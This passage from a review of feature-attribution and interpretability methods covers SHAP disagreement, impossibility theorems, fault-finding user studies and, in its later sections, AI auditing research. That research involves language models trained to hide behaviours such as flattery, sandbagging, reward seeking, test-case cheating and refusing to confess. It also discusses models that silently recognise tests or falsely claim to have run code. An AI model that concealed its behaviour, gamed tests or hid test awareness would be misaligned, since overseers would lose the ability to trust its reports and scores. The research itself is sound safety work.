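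*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* defines faithfulness to require that the original model was trained on the kinds of altered input used in the test. Developers can meet this requirement by training their own models on such input, but auditors of a finished model cannot.

### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The team then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets.

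Their simplest measure is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common. This can overstate how well the methods agree. For a network that predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven features, the team compared the top five. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and random lists would share 71% on average. Comparing the order of the features is more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. In a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions.

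On photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on the size of the features they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP scored large patches, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners how they resolve conflicts between explanation methods. In 86% of responses, practitioners either described an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or said they had no solution.

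Faithful explanation methods can disagree because they can measure different things. Suppose a model's score is 3 × age + 1 × prior offences, with both features measured as distances from their averages. For a person of average age with two more offences than average, the gradients are 3 for age and 1 for offences, which ranks age first, while the Shapley values are 0 and 2, which ranks it last. Both methods describe the model exactly. *GRANITE* (2026) therefore compares only explanations of the same kind of behaviour and influence, and traces the remaining disagreement to how methods fill in missing features and treat interactions.

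Random sampling also makes explanations harder to interpret. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results for a single case varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's. LIME seemed less affected by grouping ages into bins, but its noise may have hidden a real effect.

### Two identical features

Interventional and conditional Shapley values differ when features are correlated, as they did for the model 10 × A. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) work through an equivalent case in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. The model is *f* = x₁, where x₁ is 0 or 1 equally often, and a second feature, x₂, always equals x₁. For a case with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the Shapley values of the two features must add up to ½. The table gives the model's expected output when only some of the features are known.

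| Known features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | ½ | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value of x₂ averages what it adds when it comes first and when it comes second:

interventional: ½ × (½ − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0

conditional: ½ × (1 − ½) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ¼

x₂ gets either none of the credit or half of it, depending on the method, because the two methods measure different things. The interventional method measures how the output changes when someone changes one entry and leaves the others alone. The conditional method measures how much learning that entry's value reveals about the output.

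Janzing and colleagues argue that only interventional Shapley values correctly describe dropping a feature from a model's input. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends interventional values for loan applicants who want to know why a model rejected them, and conditional values for biologists using a sparse model to study relationships in their data.

Conditional Shapley values can't show an auditor whether a model uses race directly. However, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that they can help to expose proxies for race. If a lender's model ignores race but relies on postcode, which is correlated with it, race can still receive a nonzero conditional value.

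Interventional values rely on unrealistic mixed records, here x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. As *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) explains, this makes the model extrapolate to regions with little or no training data. To see the effect, consider the model

*g* = x₁ + 5(x₁ − x₂)

On every real record the bracket is zero, so *g* and *f* make identical predictions. But for the same case, the interventional credits for *g* are 3 for x₁ and −2.5 for x₂. These credits describe the formula accurately, but they give no information about how the model treats the existing patients. The difference from *f* would matter if a new hospital recorded the two features differently.

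Giving credit to the pair as a whole avoids the problem in this example, because both methods then give the pair ½ for both models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups.

When two features are nearly interchangeable, retraining can change which one a model relies on. One version may rely on income and the next, equally accurate, on the ratio of debt to income. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order all at once, because a faithful ranking has to reverse when the model's reliance on the two features does. They found such instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over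 at least 25 models reduced reversals to below 1%, with interchangeable features ranked as tied.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes this problem, in which the models differ, from disagreement between explanation methods about a single model. A developer releasing one particular model can accept a ranking that would change after retraining, but has to repeat the analysis each time the model is retrained. An average over 25 models is better evidence about the data, but it may misdescribe the model being released.

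### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) shows that SHAP and integrated gradients may be no better than guessing for answering basic questions about a model.

For example, two hypothetical models might predict a patient's risk from a single feature, the dose of a drug. Both predict a 10% risk at the baseline dose of 0 and a 30% risk at the patient's dose of 5. In model A, the risk rises steadily with the dose. In model B, it peaks at 40% at a dose of 4 and is falling at 5. The credits must add up to the change from the baseline, so the dose gets 20 percentage points in both models. This number doesn't show whether a slightly higher dose would raise or lower the predicted risk.

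The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a developer has a rule for deciding from a feature's credit whether the model behaves in a certain way. Its *sensitivity* is how often it detects the behaviour when it is present, and its *specificity* is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent, each for the least favourable model. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin achieves exactly 1.

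The proof needs several conditions. The method must satisfy completeness, so that its credits add up as they do in the dose example. It must also be *linear*, meaning that in an additive model each feature gets the credit it would get alone. The set of possible models must be rich enough that a model's behaviour near the case barely restricts its behaviour elsewhere, which is true of moderately large neural networks. The feature must be continuous or at least take more than a few values, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of the case.

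Under these conditions, a positive credit does not guarantee that raising the feature raises the output, and a credit of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect. The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients, and gradients correctly indicate the effect of small enough changes. It also does not apply to linear models, and it does not apply directly to yes-or-no features such as asthma. The theorem concerns the worst-case model, so it does not establish whether ordinary training produces models for which credits are misleading in this way.

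Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to tell if raising a feature raised the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method performed close to guessing. The image test was harsh because it treated single pixels as features, and one pixel rarely affects the output much.

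An alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs. If a watermark covers ten pixels and the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect, with no false alarms, over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features considered together, while testing asthma alone takes only two runs per patient.

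### Explanations of simple and complex models

The most general answer so far is that explanations become informative when the developer already knows that the model is fairly simple. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) considers all the models that could have produced a given prediction, and calls an explanation *informative* if it reduces the range of predictions these models could make on other cases.

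If a model could be arbitrarily complex, gradients, SHAP values and the counterfactuals that ordinary search methods find are uninformative. This holds even for additive models whose curves can jump anywhere. A SHAP value may correctly show that being 60 adds 0.8 to a patient's score, but the curve could drop sharply at 61. Any finite number of explanations has the same problem, even a plot of thousands of SHAP values. With an explainable boosting machine, the developer can look at the whole age curve.

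SHAP values become informative when the model is a decision tree of limited depth, and gradients become informative when they can't change too quickly from one case to the next. Günther and colleagues recommend giving people such facts about the model along with the explanation. A developer may have to restrict the model's complexity to make its explanations reliable, which brings back part of the trade-off between explainability and performance.

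Their definition tests only whether an explanation contains any information, however little. The proof for trees of depth *K* uses more than 2^*K* test points. A thousand boosted trees of depth six are equivalent to one tree of depth up to 6,000, so this guarantee may be useless for a typical boosted model. The negative results, however, count only the models that an explanation rules out with certainty, and developers can often act on probabilities. They leave the probabilistic case to future research.

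*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a narrower problem with ignoring features whose SHAP values have a low average size over real records, as many people do. It presents a model that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero on every possible real record. As with *g*, the cause is the model's behaviour on combinations of values that never occur. Developers can fix this by shuffling each column of the table separately before computing the SHAP values. A low average on the shuffled table means that the feature has little effect, even when Kernel SHAP only approximates the values, but a high average doesn't prove that the feature matters for real patients, since x₂ in *g* would also get one.

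### What the defenders' replies rescue

People who want to hide a model's behaviour can also manipulate its explanations, but the problems above arise even without manipulation. Defenders of post-hoc methods have good answers to some of these problems.

One reply is to state the question before choosing a method. This largely resolves the case of identical features and removes disagreements between methods that measure different things, but it does not make any one method suitable for every question. A developer who wants to know what happens when a dose rises slightly should change the dose and rerun the model, because a Shapley value does not measure that effect.

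Defenders also recommend testing methods on cases with a known answer, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* did with constructed images. Success can justify using a method on similar models and faults, though results from artificial images may not carry over to X-rays. Krishna and colleagues object that real applications seldom have a known answer, but developers can sometimes obtain one by intervening in the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 sparse-autoencoder features with the effects of strengthening or weakening those features in a language model. The correlation was only 0.26 to 0.28 for the size of the effects and was not significant for their direction. A developer who relied on the signs of the SHAP values without this check could easily have adjusted a feature the wrong way.

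The most modest reply is to treat explanations as a source of hypotheses, so that a false lead wastes only the time needed to test it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats them as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. *XALIGN* (2026) suggests using disagreement between explanations to find cases that need closer study, since it may indicate interactions, sparse data or unstable behaviour. Günther and colleagues also accept explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data and debugging.

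This reply does not help with faults that the explanations miss. If no explanation points to asthma, the developer has no reason to test how the model treats it, and the lack of a warning is not evidence that the model is safe. A list of hypotheses would not have settled the pneumonia team's worry about what else its networks had learned.

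## Whether explanations reveal faults before release

A developer can accept a partly wrong explanation if it leads to a fault that ordinary testing would have missed. Researchers usually test whether explanations do this by planting a fault in a model and asking people, or more recently other AI systems, to find it with and without explanations. The early results were encouraging, though some of the faults were easy to find.

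### Early successes

The inventors of LIME deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow.

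| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations seem to have helped, but the test was easy. Both of the model's mistakes already suggested that it was relying on snow, and nearly half of the students had guessed this without an explanation. The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the pictures twice.

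Another of the team's experiments is closer to a real release decision. Their model for telling Christian from atheist messages, which relied on words like "Posting", was right on 94.0% of held-out messages but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. A second version, trained after removing many of the misleading words, was right on 88.6% of the messages and 69.0% of the web pages. A developer who trusted the held-out score would have released the worse model. The team recruited 100 people for each explanation method, without selecting for knowledge of machine learning, and showed them explanations of a few messages from both models. Most picked the better model, even with a cruder method than LIME. Other recruits crossed out words they thought should not matter, and retraining without those words made the worse model more accurate on the web pages.

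Researchers call a model that relies on a spurious cue a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) reports that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and failed when he could not see them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found such a fault, which they had not planted, in an image classifier that was very accurate on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the pixels of a picture. For some horse pictures, most of the score went to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's answer, and pasting it onto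 a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

People can't read thousands of these maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program, SpRAy, that sorts them into groups. It calculates numbers called eigenvalues from the similarities between the maps. If the maps form four well-separated groups, the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. For horses, SpRAy found four groups of maps. One group highlighted the horse and rider, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted the source tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures.

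SpRAy also found a fault that people had missed when they inspected the maps. A neural network trained on the same photographs accepted only square pictures, so software filled in the edges of the others. The filling around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the network's output.

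Explanations have also exposed faults in scientific models. *Chemical and biological language models in molecular design* describes neural networks that seemed to have learned how drug molecules bind to proteins. Control calculations and explanations later showed that the networks mostly relied on memorised molecules. According to the paper, researchers have often identified such cases only in retrospect. Success stories also can't show how often explanations miss faults, because undetected faults go uncounted. Measuring that requires planting known faults and checking how many the explanations reveal.

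### Cues that nobody suspects

The students in the husky experiment knew about spurious cues, and being asked how the model told the animals apart prompted them to look for one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody suspects the cue. They trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets they marked one category with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

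To check that a network had learned the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had placed in other categories:

spurious score = share of those pictures that move to the marked category

If the tag moves 90 of 100 X-rays, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 and sound if its scores for all the cues were below 0.1. They then measured how similar the saliency maps were to the correct answer and to one another. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity and anything above 0.75 means high similarity. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays:

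| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map of a tagged image, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps of an untagged image from the faulty and the sound network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

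A developer who already suspects the tag can see it in the faulty network's maps. But the sound network's maps also partly highlight the tag, so a developer could wrongly suspect that network too. On untagged images, Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same map for both networks. The other methods produce different maps, but a developer rarely has a sound copy of the network for comparison, and the difference wouldn't reveal the tag, which isn't in the image. With blurred backgrounds, the methods worked poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

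The comparison on untagged images assumes that the developer never sees an image containing the cue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had not suspected the horse tag, but found it because many of the pictures they examined contained it. Explanations can therefore reveal an unsuspected cue if it is visible and common in the test data. They are much less likely to reveal a cue that is rare in that data.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for release. Ratings ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among participants who did not know that the classifier might rely on spurious cues, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation tested. A rating of 3 is neutral, so the explanations made people more hesitant but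 did not lead them to reject the classifier. One method, which ranks the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, lowered the rating for sound classifiers just as much.

Among the participants who knew about possible cues, only those using TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, with a median rating of 2. TCAV tests concepts that an analyst has named in advance, so it suits this situation but can't find a cue that nobody has thought of. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown cues. However, EDS scores the explanation methods, and a method can score well even if a person looking at its output wouldn't notice the cue.

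### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

Reading a model directly avoids misleading explanations, but people can still overlook its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula. Some participants could see the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, and everyone saw the same predicted prices.

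The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at predicting its output for ordinary apartments. For the strange apartment, however, people who could see a formula stayed closer to its inflated price than people who couldn't. A second experiment with prices typical of the whole country gave the same result. DARPA's trials, by contrast, had found explanations most useful when the AI was wrong.

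Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the unusual layout. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Developers have more time than these participants and can test unusual apartments on purpose, but they still need a way to find the cases that deserve attention. SpRAy does this by grouping maps.

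Other user studies have had mixed results on whether explanations help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes several studies in which explanations did not significantly improve people's performance. In one, explanations helped no more than showing the model's confidence. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a study in which feature-based explanations tended to make people rely more on the AI when it was wrong.

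*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the disagreement. It reanalyses two experiments, one on spotting deceptive texts and one on judging whether texts were positive or negative. Explanations reliably improved people's decisions in the first but made little difference in the second, where they contained almost nothing useful that people didn't already know. An explanation of the husky classifier is useful because it shows which part of the picture the classifier used, which people can't otherwise tell.

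Averaging the studies would not establish whether explanations help developers find faults before release. The meta-analysis *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) includes ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance, with 98 measured effects from 14 tasks. The tasks include predicting whether someone will reoffend, screening baggage and sorting recyclable waste. In nearly all the tasks, people used a model to help them decide individual cases, and no task involved judging whether the model was fit for release.

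### Auditing games

Researchers use *auditing games* to test fault-finding in language models. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. In a 2025 game, three of the four teams discovered that a model secretly pursued high scores from its training process. In another game that year, teams that could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming. These games need skilled people, who can't repeat a game once they know its answer.

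In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They gave each copy of the open model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour either with sample conversations that display it or with documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models in all.

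The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length, then submits ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour and succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
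| Writing the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing from chosen opening words, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool. Without it, the three black-box tools were no better than ordinary chat, so most of the improvement came from trying many different prompts. Several of the white-box tools read activations from only 50 general prompts, so they had fewer chances to detect behaviour that appears only in particular situations. The results therefore don't prove that a model's activations contain less information than its answers.

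White-box tools helped most with the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training not to confess. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

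One model trained on documents was sceptical about regulating AI. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which found active features related to AI governance. But it succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and none of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

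Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often fail to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, a strong hint. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating, which a better investigator might have found with the same tool.

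### How the test models were trained

A planted fault may be easier to find inside a model than a natural one, because adding a behaviour through short, specialised training tends to leave traces in the model's activations, even in unrelated conversations. To test how much this matters, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used several training methods to give small language models the same three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines in military discussions. Within each group, they matched how often the models showed the quirk, so that differences in behaviour would not explain why it was easier to find in some models than in others.

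One tool they tested, the *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led an AI investigator to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When the researchers trained a fresh model on the answers of a quirky one, the success rate fell to 16.3%. It was 10.8% for models whose quirk came from examples mixed into one stage of their original training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise.

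The strongest results also usually came from comparing a quirky model with a version without the quirk, which developers of a new model may not have. The models in this study were tiny by current standards and their quirks were harmless, so the percentages may not apply to large models. Even so, the modest benefit of white-box tools in AuditBench may overstate how much they help with faults that arise in ordinary training.

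### Predicting which cars a model will buy

AuditBench tests whether an agent can name a hidden behaviour. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) use a more exact test, predicting a model's decisions. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no by following a hidden decision tree. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car described by ten features, such as its year, colour and horsepower. The tree uses between one and four of these features.

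Zhong and colleagues studied models that made decisions using an invented rule, such as "buy if the car is red and was made after 2015". They trained some models to give the true reason for their decisions, some to give no reason, and some to give a false one, such as "yes, because the horsepower is above 200". An AI agent saw a model's decisions about ten random cars, then predicted the model's decisions about 90 others. In some runs, the agent also received the output of one explanation tool for the same ten cars. The table shows the agent's average accuracy across the car scenario and two others.

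| Information given to the agent | Model gives no reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

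When a model gives its true reasons, asking for them works best and doesn't require access to its internals. When it gives false reasons or none, gradients and *relevance patching*, a related way of scoring how much each feature affects the output, add roughly three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing give no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues then examined what the tools' scores measured. Whether a feature was part of the hidden rule accounted for 56% of the variation in its score under relevance patching, but about 2% or less under the sparse autoencoder methods. The autoencoder methods could show that the model had registered the car's colour but not whether colour affected its decision, a weakness they share with probes.

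Even the benefit from gradients is modest. Zhong and colleagues also wrote a simple program designed around the fact that the hidden rule was a decision tree, but with no access to the model's internals. It classified each new car by a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. Its accuracy was 77.1% for models that gave no reasons, almost the same as the agent's with gradients. Knowing the rule's form therefore helped about as much as seeing the gradients, but developers of a real language model don't have that knowledge.

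The agent also couldn't choose which cars to ask about. A developer could use about ten more queries to change one car's features one at a time and see directly which changes reverse the decision about that car. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting the agent choose its own queries as a next step, which would give the white-box tools a harder baseline to beat.

### Faults that nobody planted

Planted rules have a known answer, but they may not resemble natural faults. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) instead looked for odd behaviour that models had acquired in ordinary training. Their AI investigator read 30 responses to each prompt, picked something unexpected, and ran 5 to 15 experiments in which it edited the prompt and sampled new responses.

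For example, a program contained a function called randomNum whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". Of 30 responses from Google's Gemma 3 27B, 26 stated that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, but it returns numbers from 2 to 11. After the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the mistake, so the misleading names had caused nearly all of the errors.

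Each experiment provides a known answer to whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues counted the answer as yes if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as no if the change was at most 15 points. They asked other AI agents to predict the answers from the original conversation. Some of these agents could also use an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language.

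None of the three tools improved the predictions for either model tested. This was true with three different AI systems as the predictor, and remained true after another AI had spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. The tools sometimes provided useful clues, but at other times they misled the predictor. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the tool that writes descriptions made this connection explicit in only 0.6% of cases.

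The test excluded methods that change a model's activations, because using them is close to running the experiment itself. The negative result therefore applies only to tools that read activations. It also concerns behaviour that a developer can investigate without explanations by editing prompts, and a full set of edits cost only one or two dollars. White-box tools would be most valuable where no edit gives a clear answer, such as when a model may have silently recognised a test.

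Supporters often recommend these tools as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because some of its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. They described each behaviour to the language model Claude Opus without mentioning the cause, and it could guess all four causes. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, and whoever writes such a description already knows the cause. But the cases suggest that a fair test of any such tool is whether it produces hypotheses that a capable person or model wouldn't have had anyway.

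### Changing a model's internals

Methods that change the model have had more success. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) looked for bias in simulated decisions about court cases, credit, college admissions and medical diagnosis. The usual black-box test changes words that reveal a person's gender or race and checks whether the decision changes. But a model may also infer gender from someone's job or hobbies, which this test doesn't change.

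Cyberey and colleagues therefore change the concept inside the model. They find a direction **v** in the activations that represents gender, remove whatever part of the activations **h** already lies along it, and add a chosen amount λ:

**h**′ = **h** − (part of **h** along **v**) + λ**v**

If the decision changes with λ, it depends on that direction. This test often found substantial bias where the standard black-box test found little. The direction might represent more than gender, but Cyberey and colleagues report that moving along it had little effect on other information relevant to the decision. They also confirmed the bias with a different set of changes to the text. This makes the finding more convincing, but it also means a better black-box test could have found the same fault.

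Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use access to a model's weights without trying to explain them. They train a small share of the adjustable weights, usually 3% to 25%, on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn to show it more readily than one that does not. They measure this as

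recovery = (behaviour score after training the small share) / (score after training all the adjustable weights)

The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but Kane and colleagues did not detect this with their ordinary test prompts. With 5% of the weights in training, recovery was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an earlier large-scale search had also failed to find in the model. A developer must still suspect a behaviour before testing for it, but does not have to guess which situation triggers it. The team has not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

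### Internal analysis in system cards

AI companies often publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the safety tests they ran. Karvonen and colleagues describe how Anthropic's cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 used interpretability tools to look for things the models had not put into words, such as awareness of being tested, reasoning about how a grader would score them, and negative emotions. Nobody can check the tools' output directly, because there are no known answers to compare it with. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the examples come with warnings about how far to trust them.

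So far, explanations have most clearly affected how developers interpret their own test results. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests revealed that its perfect score was too high. According to cheema, Anthropic's tools suggested that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had recognised many of its tests without saying so. In both cases, the internal analysis gave Anthropic a reason to trust a good score less. It is much harder to justify trusting a model more on the basis of such analysis, because a tool that finds nothing may have missed the problem.
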